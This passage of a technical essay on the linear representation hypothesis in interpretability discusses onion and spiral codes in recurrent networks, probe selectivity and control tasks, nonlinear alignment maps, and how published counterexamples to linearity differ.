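They learned one vector *e* for each of the 30 tokens, along with the vectors *g*, *γ*, *β* and *b*, which determine how the scale $s_j$ changes with position. The powers and products are taken entry by entry. The table gives the percentage of edits after which the network output exactly the intended sequence.

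| Size of state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaled token vectors | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

With *γ* and *β* fixed at 1, the edit couldn't learn how the scale changes with position, and its accuracy fell to 21%.

The success of the edit with scaled vectors, in the last row, is weak evidence for an onion code, because the edit also works on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works there because $s_j$ has a separate value for every entry of the state, so it can approximate the effect of gates that close at different times. The case for an onion code in the small networks therefore depends more on the gates and on the failure of the other two edits.

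The method may have failed because it doesn't work on small states. To check, they trained GRUs that received a blank token instead of their own previous output while repeating. At size 64, copying pairs worked in 95% of cases, while the edit with scaled vectors worked in only 41%. So the method can find linear subspaces in a state of that size when they exist.

This control also shows that lack of space cannot fully explain onion codes at size 64. Csordás and colleagues argue that a linear code needs a direction for each combination of token and position, or nearly 300 directions in 64 dimensions, whereas an onion code needs only 30. But the networks without feedback solved the task perfectly at size 64 with a linear code, slightly better than the onion networks did. Lack of space may be decisive at size 48, where the networks without feedback struggled, but at size 64 the opportunity to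 use feedback seems to matter as much.

### Peeling off one token at a time

To show how feedback helps, Csordás and colleagues built a simpler network with an onion code. It writes each token at 0.4 times the scale of the one before:

$$h = e_1 + 0.4\,e_2 + 0.16\,e_3 + \dots$$

where $e_j$ is now the vector for the *j*-th token in the sequence. Suppose the token vectors have length one and are orthogonal. The scales of all the later tokens add up to at most 0.67, so even if those tokens are all the same, they can't outweigh the first. Any factor below 0.5 guarantees this. The network outputs the token with the largest share of the state, receives that token as its next input and subtracts it at the right scale. The next token is then the largest. For the sequence A, B, B, the steps are:

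| State | Largest token | Subtract |
|---|---|---|
| *A* + 0.56*B* | A | *A* |
| 0.56*B* | B | 0.4*B* |
| 0.16*B* | B | 0.16*B* |

All five networks of this kind that they trained repeated their test sequences perfectly.

Numerical precision limits how many tokens an onion code can store. With a scaling factor of 0.4, the ninth token's vector is less than a thousandth as long as the first's. The GRUs still learned onion codes easily with 16-bit numbers that keep only two or three significant digits, possibly because many entries of the state carry the same information.

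Csordás and colleagues then trained several probes to recover the whole sequence from the final state. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy for GRUs of size 64.

| Probe | GRUs trained with feedback | GRUs trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 89 |
| Multilayer network | 4 | 95 |
| GRU without feedback | 25 | 98 |
| GRU with feedback | 98 | 100 |
| Onion probe | 97 | 96 |

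The onion probe finds the token stored at the largest magnitude, subtracts it at a learned scale and repeats. Like the edit with scaled vectors, it works on both kinds of network. The two kinds differ in that the linear and multilayer probes do badly on the networks trained with feedback.

These scores seem to count whole sequences, since guessing a single token would be right 3% of the time. A linear probe that decoded each token correctly half the time would get fewer than 1% of seven-token sequences completely right, so a probe that scores 1% may still decode many individual tokens. If the network uses an onion code, a linear probe should do well on the first token and badly on later ones. Reporting the probe's accuracy at each position would have tested this directly.

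Csordás and colleagues also write that an onion code is "impossible to decode" without feedback. This is true of the probes they tried, but not of the code. The onion probe receives only the final state, and creates the feedback itself by subtracting its own guesses. The information is all there, and the other nonlinear probes failed to learn the procedure that extracts it. (How much a nonlinear probe's success would prove is a separate matter.)

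### What exactly fails

In the simplified network, a linear readout can detect whether the first token is A, because A's share of the state is at least 1 if it is and at most 0.67 if it isn't. Detecting whether the second token is A is impossible, however we choose the weights. Suppose the readout gives the vector for A a score of *α* and the vector for B a score of *β*. Leaving out the constant, which is the same in every row, the scores of the four two-token sequences are:

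| Sequence | Score | Is the second token A? |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | *α* + 0.4*α* | Yes |
| B, A | *β* + 0.4*α* | Yes |
| A, B | *α* + 0.4*β* | No |
| B, B | *β* + 0.4*β* | No |

For a threshold to work, the first two rows must score higher than the last two. But "A, A" scores higher than "A, B" only if *α* is greater than *β*, and "B, A" scores higher than "A, B" only if *β* is greater than *α*. The same contradiction arises for any factor between 0 and 1, and adding dimensions to the state doesn't help, because both positions still use the same directions.

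The state is still additive, with one term for the token at each position. The onion edit relies on this property, so its 87% success rate at size 64 is evidence that the real GRUs have it too, at least approximately. Csordás and colleagues did not measure *D* on the states, and some of the failed edits may be due to interactions between tokens.

The code breaks two other conditions. Engels and colleagues require the subspaces of different features to be nearly orthogonal, but here they are identical. In his 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah requires a shorter vector to mean the same thing less strongly, but shrinking the vector for "A is first" to 40% of its length gives the vector for "A is second".

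Olah's warning about going back to the drawing board, which Csordás and colleagues quote, seems only partly right for onion codes. A weight matrix still acts on each term of the sum separately, but it turns "A is first" and "A is second" into two vectors that again differ only in length. No linear step can change this, so understanding how the network tells positions apart requires studying its nonlinear steps.

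A sparse autoencoder would also mislead researchers. For the sequence A, B, B, it would probably find a feature for B with a strength of 0.56. A researcher might label the feature "B is in the sequence" and ignore its strength, which encodes B's two positions.

A defender of linearity could use this description to argue that the features are the 30 tokens, each with a strength that indicates how soon it is due. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nonlinear codes can be seen as linear ones "with more exotic features". Under this description, the simplified network's state is a sum of one-dimensional features that a weighted sum can read exactly. The description is also fairly natural, since the network always outputs the strongest token next. But it explains only the next output, and the order of the sequence is still not linearly readable. To find out where else B occurs, we have to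 split 0.56 into 0.4 and 0.16, which is the sawtooth problem again.

### When the direction turns as well

In the edit by Csordás and colleagues, the scale $s_j$ is a list of numbers, one for each entry of the state. If some entries shrink faster than others, a token's vector changes direction as well as length from one position to the next. Csordás and colleagues describe the direction as constant but do not report the angle between a token's vectors at different positions.

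*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) measured this angle in an LSTM that repeats English words. The network has 128 units, reads words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds), and was trained on the 30,000 most frequent words. The paper isolated each phoneme's contribution by subtracting the network's state before the phoneme from its state after it. These contributions got shorter towards the end of the word, as in an onion code. The LSTM had learned this shortening, since it was absent in networks with random weights. But the same phoneme's contribution also changed direction with position, and its directions were similar at neighbouring positions and nearly orthogonal at distant ones.

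They therefore proposed a "spiral" code, in which each phoneme's vector turns as it shrinks. In the matching edit, the scale for each entry oscillates while it decays. They compared this edit with the earlier ones by changing one phoneme at a time, for instance turning "ant" into "ast". The table gives the percentage of edits that produced exactly the intended word.

| Edit | Intended word is made up | Intended word is real |
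|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| One subspace per two neighbouring positions | 17.3 | 22.7 |
| Onion | 63.1 | 90.1 |
| Spiral | 72.3 | 92.7 |

The improvement for made-up words came mainly from later positions, where the onion edit does much worse. This makes sense because a scale that shrinks with each position differs little between the fifth phoneme and the sixth. Extra flexibility doesn't explain the improvement, since the spiral formula has fewer parameters than the onion one. However, a version that learned each position's scale separately reached about 77%, so the spiral formula doesn't capture everything about how this network encodes position.

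Edits using the single-position subspaces, which failed completely in the results above, succeeded 57% of the time when the words before and after the edit were both real English words from the training set. The spiral and onion edits also did better when the result was a real word. The decoder was trained on English words, so it may turn an imperfect edit into the right word if that word resembles them. Consistent with this, the spiral edit's success on made-up words rose from 72% to 87% when Momeni and colleagues excluded words with three-phoneme sequences that never occur in the training words.

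The turning makes positions easier to separate with a linear map. The framework in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) helps to explain why. It describes the states of GRUs that copy up to six digits as sums in which each term combines a vector for the digit with a vector for its position. If the position vectors are linearly independent and the state keeps every product of a digit-vector entry and a position-vector entry, a linear map can isolate the digit at any position. In a pure onion code, the position vectors are all multiples of one another, so no linear map can isolate the digits.

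The spiral lies between the two. As the angle between position vectors grows, the code approaches one with a separate subspace for each position, which fits the generalised hypothesis. Momeni and colleagues propose testing whether this angle grows towards 90 degrees in larger networks. Such growth would explain why the linear edits of Csordás and colleagues worked better in networks with larger states. So far, the evidence that the vectors turn comes from a single trained network.

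Their study also offers some evidence that magnitude codes occur outside one artificial task. In recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine people listening to sentences, the change in the response from one phoneme to the next got smaller towards the end of a word, and not just because later phonemes are easier to predict. But the recordings don't show that the brain uses this difference to keep track of order, and there were too few repetitions of each phoneme to test for turning.

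### Do larger models use such codes?

In their survey, Lee and colleagues name a GRU as the only model with an onion code. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes the finding to "reduced-scale LLMs" as well, but Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs. They suspect that transformers and state-space models could learn such codes but say they have not checked.

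They acknowledge reasons for doubt. The pure form appeared only in networks with at most 64 entries in the state, on a task of repeating random tokens. The network must also read an onion code in a fixed order. To read the fifth token, it first has to remove the four before it, and a mistake at any layer corrupts the ones below. This suits copying a sequence forwards or backwards, but most uses of memory in a language model are less orderly. To answer a question about a story, for example, a model may need a detail from the middle.

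They reply that large language models also need to compress, because they represent very many features in comparatively short activation vectors. This is true, but when few features are active at once, superposition already meets much of that need, using directions that probes can read. Their own networks that lacked feedback also worked in a small space without onion codes. The need to compress is therefore, by itself, a weak reason to expect them in language models.

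A better reason is that language models, like the GRUs, receive each token they produce as their next input. If a model plans several words ahead, it could store the next word at the largest scale and remove it after writing it. Transformers rescale their activation vectors, but this would not prevent such a code, because rescaling changes the length of the whole vector and preserves the proportions between its parts. Transformers need such a code less than GRUs do, though, because attention gives them access to the vectors of earlier tokens, so they don't have to pack a whole sequence into one state.

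The closest evidence from a transformer goes against magnitude codes. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested whether certain attention heads signal a token's position by the length of the vector they write. Length correlated only weakly with position, at most 0.31 in absolute value. Instead, the heads wrote position as a smooth curve in two dimensions. However, this result concerns the position of a single token, whereas an onion code packs several tokens into one vector.

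State-space models such as Mamba are more likely candidates, because they also compress the past into a state of fixed size. *Retrievit* (2026) found that state-space models trained on a retrieval task arranged their embeddings for position labels along a spiral, with neighbouring positions next to each other, while transformers did not. The spiral shows that these models represent which positions are close together, but it does not show how they store the items at those positions.

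*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports that 99.98% of the features that sparse autoencoders found in the middle layers of Mamba had a close match in the transformer Pythia. This suggests that the two architectures represent most concepts similarly. It provides little evidence about onion codes, because a sparse autoencoder would record several tokens stored along one direction as a single feature with an unusual strength.

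Nobody seems to have looked for onion codes directly in a state-space model, although the methods exist. Researchers could train one to repeat sequences, measure the length and direction of each token's contribution to the recurrent state at every position, and then check which positions a linear probe can read. If the model uses an onion code, a token's contribution should have the same direction at every position but a different length, and the probe should succeed only at the position with the largest scale. In a model whose state fades with each step, that might be the last token rather than the first.

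## What a nonlinear readout can and cannot prove

In the smallest GRUs, a nonlinear probe could recover whole sequences and a linear probe could not. Such a result could mean that the network stores the property in a nonlinear code, but the activations may instead contain only the variables from which the probe computes the property. The first Othello probes seem to have computed a disc's color this way, from whether the disc belonged to the player to move and which player that was.

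In the extreme case, the probe does all the computation a task requires. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. For example, if every word of a sentence can still be recovered from a model's first layer, a large enough probe could learn to translate the sentence into French from that layer, although the model has hardly begun to process it.

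### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an older recurrent language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. They also used a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

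| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its tiny advantage on the real tags is therefore no evidence of a nonlinear code. The linear probe learns 71% of the random tags, so even a linear probe can memorise a lot.

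The gap was larger when the probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe that scores each pair of words with a single matrix got 89.0% right, and one with a hidden layer got 92.3%. But the probe with the hidden layer also got 93.0% on a control task in which each word was randomly assigned a rule, such as "attach to the first word". When Hewitt and Liang tuned both probes for selectivity, the simpler one got 91.0% and the other got 90.5%.

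Control tasks measure how well a probe memorises, but a probe can be bad at memorising and still compute the property itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that in real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best probe for the control task only memorises. In Othello, a probe with two hidden units can compute colour by multiplying owner and turn, but it is far too small to memorise random labels for millions of positions. It would therefore look highly selective even though it computes the colour itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far when it takes high selectivity to show that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

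Selectivity also depends on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the same probes were run on a model with random weights, so the control task measures more than the probe. Hewitt and Liang similarly found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy on real tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

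A control can be more informative if it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed hidden states. Such a probe could do well using only a state's position, by predicting that position's success rate. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they relied on more than position.

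### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Interventions test what the network does with an activation, but they can run into the same problem. Researchers often have to train a separate model to find where to intervene, and that model can itself perform the computation they attribute to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) shows how much the trained model can contribute.

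One task is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm labels the first name A and the second B. It answers B if the third name is A (the ABAB pattern) and A if the third name is B (the ABBA pattern). In this example the third name is Kristi, which is B, so the answer is Juana.

To claim that a model uses this algorithm, we have to say where its activations store the order. An alignment map φ does this. It is an invertible function that turns an activation vector into an equally long list of new coordinates, some of which we assign to the order. We then run the model on two prompts, a base and a source, and combine their coordinates:

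$$h^* = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi_{\text{order}}(h_{\text{source}}),\ \varphi_{\text{rest}}(h_{\text{base}})\big)$$

If the sentence about the mango is the base and the source has the order ABAB, the model should now answer Kristi. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the model gives the algorithm's answer. Researchers train φ to maximize this accuracy while keeping the model's weights fixed. If φ is a rotation, this is a search for linear subspaces, like the one that failed on the smallest GRUs.

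Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They prove that for any algorithm and any network, some φ gives perfect accuracy, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
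4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

In a simplified version of the proof, the inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and $\varphi$ maps the activation for input $k$ to the coordinates $(k, k)$. We assign the first coordinate to the algorithm's variable. If the base is input 2 and the source is input 3, the intervention produces $(3, 2)$. No input has these coordinates, so we can choose which activation $\varphi^{-1}$ maps them to. They identify both inputs and so determine the algorithm's answer, and we choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then contains a table of all the right answers, so its success is not evidence about how the network works.

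The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one, using invertible neural networks as nonlinear maps. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn to complete the sentences about names, but nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size, where random guessing would give 50%. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they violate its fifth assumption, so this result is separate evidence that a map can perform the task instead of the network.

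Another experiment used small three-layer networks on the task of determining whether two pairs of vectors either both matched or both differed. The best nonlinear map reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, compared with 50% for guessing. But for one algorithm, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer, even the nonlinear maps stayed near 50% on the trained network, so a map that exists in theory can still be too complicated to learn.

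Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to use a known algorithm for a logic problem that has two equivalent solutions: "(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)", and "*q* and (*p* or *r*)". With linear maps, the algorithm the network had learned scored about 100% and the other about 65% or 75%. With nonlinear maps, both scored close to 100%, so the test no longer showed which algorithm the network used. This comparison favours linear maps, though, because the training forced the networks to store the variables in particular neurons.

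The main experiment with names tested the maps on new sentences, but the names in them also appeared in the training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested entirely new names, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear one reasonably accurate. The paper's discussion mentions only the failure to generalise, but the contrast between the two models is more useful because it suggests that a stricter test can separate a trained network from a random one. So far, this evidence comes from one task and one model size.

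None of these results shows that nonlinear representations are absent. If an unrestricted map can succeed however the network stores a variable, its success is no evidence for or against a nonlinear code. The results for linear maps are also inconclusive. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps became accurate at about the same rate as the model learned the task, which Sutter and colleagues say might incline us towards the linear hypothesis. But they could not justify this intuition formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so linear maps, too, may learn part of the task. The "dilemma" of the title is that linear maps may miss nonlinear codes, but if nonlinear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to decide how complex they may be.

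### What the next layer can read

One way to choose a limit is to ask what the network itself can read. In a transformer like GPT-2, every attention and feed-forward layer begins by normalising the activation vector:

$$\text{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and *γ* and *β* are learned. The layer then multiplies the result by a weight matrix, so each neuron in a feed-forward layer receives

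$$w \cdot \text{LN}(h) + b$$

Apart from the division by *σ*, this is a linear readout, so a neuron can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, as Elhage and colleagues argued. An attention head can also copy the feature to another position or use it to determine where to attend.

Normalisation makes the match between a linear probe and a neuron inexact. Subtracting the mean removes the direction in which all entries are equal. Dividing by *σ* turns the probe's test $v \cdot h > c$ into $v \cdot h/\sigma > c/\sigma$, whose threshold varies with the input, while the neuron's threshold is fixed. This difference matters little if *σ* is similar for most inputs.

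This argument shows that linear codes are convenient, but training might not find the most convenient code. Lee and colleagues say the idea that networks favor information that takes little computation to retrieve is largely speculative. They also discuss an earlier study of syntax that used a linear probe for a different reason, to keep the probe from learning to parse sentences itself. That reason applies whether or not the network stores syntax linearly.

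The main reply to the architectural argument is that a whole feed-forward layer can compute more than a single neuron can. It computes

$$\text{mlp}(x) = W_2\, f(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where *f* is a simple nonlinear function. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer has the same form. Whatever such a probe can recover from the normalised activations, a feed-forward layer with enough hidden units could recover too, and it could write the answer along a single direction for later layers to use.

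Some nonlinear readouts need few units. In the earlier code that stores the digits 3 and 7 as 3.7, the second digit is a sawtooth function of the stored number, with ten rises and nine drops. A layer can reproduce this function with 19 hidden units, one for each rise and drop, if each unit outputs zero below some threshold and increases linearly above it. Feed-forward layers in language models typically have thousands of units. But the drops are so steep that an error of 0.01 in the stored number can change the decoded digit by almost 1. The architecture therefore allows nonlinear codes, but using them takes additional units and layers and requires greater precision.

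This reply also suggests limiting probes to one hidden layer, no wider than the model's own feed-forward layers. That limit alone is too generous, because a probe that meets it shows only that a layer could compute something, not that any layer does. Hewitt and Liang's probe with 1,000 hidden units would meet the limit in most language models, and it learned 93% of the random tags.

### Evidence for a nonlinear code

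To make a convincing case for a nonlinear code, researchers should choose a narrow family of maps before testing, ideally a formula that follows from a hypothesis about the code. The magnitude-based edit by Csordás and colleagues, for example, has about 2,200 parameters for a GRU of size 64, too few to contain a table of answers for the roughly 20 trillion possible sequences of nine tokens.

The map should also succeed on held-out interventions, and the choice of what to hold out matters. In the experiment with names, the maps that worked on random networks still worked on new sentences but failed on new names. For a code that stores sequences, researchers could leave certain token-position pairs, such as "A in fifth place", out of training and check whether the formula predicts how to edit them.

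Researchers can test a map by training the same kind of map on a network with random weights. If that one fails, the original relies on something the network learned, but the test doesn't show what that is. The first Othello probes passed a test of this kind, yet they still seem to have computed colour themselves.

The most direct evidence that a model uses a nonlinear code would be a component that performs the readout. If some hidden units in a feed-forward layer decode a property from a nonlinear code, a linear probe for that property should fail before the layer and succeed after it. Switching off those units should remove the property from later layers and change the output accordingly. Linear probes for colour do badly at every layer of Othello-GPT, so they give no sign of such a component there.

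A model might also compute its output directly from a nonlinear code, without storing the property linearly. Researchers would then have to find units whose combined effect on the output depends on the property. They would also have to check that a simpler variable, such as a disc's owner rather than its colour, doesn't explain that effect equally well.

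## Which published claims support which notion

Lists of counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis tend to group very different results together. The survey by Lee and colleagues names six papers, on onion codes, calendar circles, number helices, a spiral for the periodic table, and centroid affinity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes three kinds of counterexample: nonlinear interactions between features, algorithms that rely on nonlinear transformations, and features spread over several interacting subspaces. It cites six works in a single bracket, so a reader can't tell which work supports which kind.

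### What the lists merge

The weekday circle and the onion code contradict different versions of the hypothesis. The circle lies in a plane, and two weighted sums recover any position on it. In an onion code, the tokens are also added together, but no weighted sum can identify which token comes second. Although *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes between features adding together and being readable by a weighted sum, it cites circles, helices and onion codes together as "alternate representation hypotheses".

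The lists also mix nonlinear computation with nonlinear representation. Both overviews cite a "Nanda et al., 2023", the survey as support for linearity and the review as a counterexample. The survey means the Othello paper, while the review seems to mean a study of small transformers that add numbers on a cycle, as on a clock face. Such a network can use the formula

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$

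which multiplies numbers, and no weighted sum can do that. But weighted sums may still recover each cosine and sine before the multiplication, and the result afterwards. A network that only ever took weighted sums would collapse into a single matrix, so every useful network computes nonlinearly, whatever code it uses.

Spreading a feature over several subspaces need not break linearity either. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, consider how a network could represent a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a duck vector *x* and a capybara vector *y* loses the information about which animal is on top. The network can keep it by applying a different matrix to each role:

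$$r = Ax + By$$

If *A* and *B* are random rotations, the vector for "duck on top" is nearly orthogonal to the one for "duck underneath", and a weighted sum of *r*'s entries can detect either. The same concept therefore has two vectors, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features, and a sparse autoencoder would probably list them as unrelated. The code still passes the addition test, because changing the animal on top shifts *r* by the same vector whichever animal is underneath. It would fail only if *r* had an extra term that depended on both animals.

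One group of results in the survey uses "linear" in another sense, to describe the relation between two activation vectors. Merullo and co-authors asked whether a single matrix and a constant vector turn a model's activation for any country into its activation for that country's capital. They found such maps for relations whose members often appear together in the training data, but failed to find them for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. A model could store every company along its own direction even if no such map from companies to executives exists.

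### What the survey's definition settles

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that would prevent some of this confusion. Researchers must first fix the model, the location in it, the feature and the data. They must then say whether their claim concerns the formation of a representation or its use. A feature with correct value *y*(*x*) is linearly represented if some matrix *W* and vector *b* satisfy

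$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\ y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where *h*(*x*) is the activation, ℓ measures the error, ε is the tolerance and the average runs over the chosen data. The model uses the representation if a specified intervention on the activation changes the output as predicted.

Whether the simplified week meets the definition depends on the choice of feature *y*. If *y* is the name of the day, the circle passes without error, because each day scores highest along its own direction. It also passes if *y* is the cosine and sine of the angle. If *y* is the day's number from 0 to 6, the best linear estimate has an average squared error of about 1.3, so the result depends on the tolerance. The survey therefore lists the circle as a counterexample, although its own definition would count it as linear for two of the three obvious choices of *y*.

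The onion code does fail if *y* is the second token, so fixing the feature separates two results that the survey's list puts together.

The number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested must exist before the last layer. They changed the activation at the number itself, which can affect the answer only if a later attention layer copies it to the end of the prompt. The survey, however, places the helix in the last layer and reports that nonlinear representations have been found there most often.

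However, the definition covers only readout and doesn't require addition or scaling. *W* can have many rows, so passing does not show that a feature has a single direction. The mean that Sarfati and colleagues studied passes at a tolerance of 1%, even though the mean and the spread don't seem to combine by addition. The onion code is additive but fails the definition. Researchers also need the addition test to find out whether the next layer's weights act on each feature separately.

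The definition is also too easy to satisfy on small datasets. With 100 prompts and 4,096-dimensional activations, some *W* will usually reproduce any labels exactly, even random ones, so researchers should measure the error on data they did not use to choose *W*.

The part about use has a similar gap, because it doesn't require the intervention to be limited to *W*. Copying a whole activation vector from a prompt about Thursday will usually produce Thursday's answer, whether or not the model reads the directions that the probe found. A stricter version would allow the intervention to change only those directions, and would measure the effect on the model's output instead of on the probe. As the survey's appendix shows, adding α times a probe's vector *v* raises the probe's own score by α‖*v*‖². This is true of any vector in any network, so a higher score isn't evidence that the model uses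 *v*.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "open" means that the evidence does not settle the point.

| Claim as published | Span dimension | Addition | Scaling | Linear readout | Causal evidence | Notion supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays form an irreducible circle | About 2, plus 1 for intensity | Holds approximately | Partly: distance from the centre tracks confidence | Cosine and sine, but not the day's number | Setting two numbers changes the answer | Generalised hypothesis, if the weekday is one feature |
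| Othello boards have a linear code | 2 per square | Not tested directly, but fixed edits work for either player | Open | Owner yes, colour no | Fixed edits change the predicted moves | One-dimensional features, if the variable is the owner |
| Truth takes up at least two dimensions | At least 2 | Fails for truth and polarity; holds roughly with a third variable | Open | Yes | Not tested | Linear readout |
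| Numbers lie on a helix | About 8 | Only if the sum of the two numbers is also a feature | Fails | Size and evenness; last digit with several weighted sums | Activations rebuilt from the formula favour the right answer | Small span and linear readout |
| Transformers represent beliefs linearly | 2 for beliefs over three states; open for the activations | Holds for independent processes | Only inside the triangle | Yes | Not tested at first; later edits shifted predictions | Generalised hypothesis, except for scaling |
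| Character counts lie on a six-dimensional curve | 6 for 95% of the variance | Not tested directly | Not tested | Yes, to within a few characters | Changing the count changes the line break, on one prompt | Small span and linear readout |
| Mean and spread lie on curves that do not add | Open | Fails, by an unknown amount | Open | Yes | Steering along the curve keeps the spread steady | Linear readout without addition |
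| Small GRUs store sequences in an onion code | All positions share the same directions | Not measured, but successful edits rely on it | Fails | Fails for whole sequences | Edits change the intended token | Addition without linear readout |

Scaling has the weakest support of the four properties. Olah's definition requires it, and no case fully meets his standard. The weekday circle comes closest, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one layer of one model. For half of the cases, nobody has settled whether scaling holds, so the lack of a case that fully meets his standard doesn't refute his version of the hypothesis. But people who cite these papers for "mathematical linearity" are mostly citing evidence for a small span or for linear readout.

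Causal evidence alone is not enough to decide between the notions. Interventions succeed both on the Othello boards, whose code is about the simplest in the table, and on the onion code, which is the least readable. A successful edit shows that the network uses the information and that the researchers' description of the code is good enough to change it, whether or not that description is linear.

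### The periodic table

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs*, found three-dimensional spirals in a language model's activations for the chemical elements. They concluded that language models encode "both linear and non-linear representations". Like the number helix, the spiral is nonlinear in the sense that the activation follows a curve as the atomic number grows, but the curve fits in three dimensions.

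Here, too, the case depends on which functions of the element the researchers are allowed to choose. Sodium, potassium and rubidium are in the same chemical family, and their atomic numbers are 11, 19 and 37. The gaps between these numbers are 8 and 18, so no circle with a fixed period longer than 2 puts all three elements at the same angle. A spiral can line up the families only if its angle depends on the element's column in the periodic table. Using the column is sensible because chemists established the columns long before language models existed.

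A three-dimensional picture of vectors with thousands of entries is always a projection. It shows that three weighted sums of those entries recover the spiral's coordinates, but not what the activations do in other dimensions. With only 118 elements, the projection could be overfitted. The spiral would be convincing evidence of structure if a projection fitted to some elements placed the others correctly. Lei and Cooper caution that testing a shape chosen in advance may oversimplify the model's nonlinear interactions.

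The shape may also depend on the layer. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) summarises that result as continuous relations between elements in the intermediate layers and sharper categories in the deeper ones. The spiral therefore supports the claim that a few quantities can be read out linearly at particular layers. It contradicts the one-dimensional claim only if an element's place in the periodic table counts as one feature rather than two, such as family and atomic number.

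### Centroid affinity

Walker and co-authors proposed centroid affinity in a 2025 workshop paper. According to the survey, their examples were handwritten digits in the vision model DINOv2 and the word "an" in GPT-2 Large. Centroid affinity concerns different vectors from those in the linear representation hypothesis.

Many networks consist of weighted sums and functions that replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions, and within each region, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) assigns each region a vector called its centroid, both for whole networks and for single layers or groups of layers. According to *GrokAlign* (2025), the centroid is the sum of the rows of the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input.

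Take a layer with two outputs, max(0, *h*₁) and max(0, *h*₂):

| Activation | Jacobian | Centroid |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | Rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (4, 6) | Rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0.01, 3) | Rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (−0.01, 3) | Rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The centroid describes what the layer does to an activation, and very different activations can have the same centroid. For example, doubling the activation from (2, 3) to (4, 6) leaves the centroid unchanged, while a tiny step across zero changes it a lot. A pattern among centroids therefore can't show whether features in the activations add, or how many dimensions those features span.

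Centroid affinity is therefore a strange counterexample to list. It may be good evidence that a network treats two kinds of input differently, which is closer to use than to formation. The idea is also compatible with linearity, since the subtitle of *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* still describes features as "directions".

### Choosing between shapes

The two overviews disagree about Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. The review cites their work as a counterexample to linearity, whereas the survey files it under critical discussions of the hypothesis. The survey's label fits better, because the method looks for shapes by linear means:

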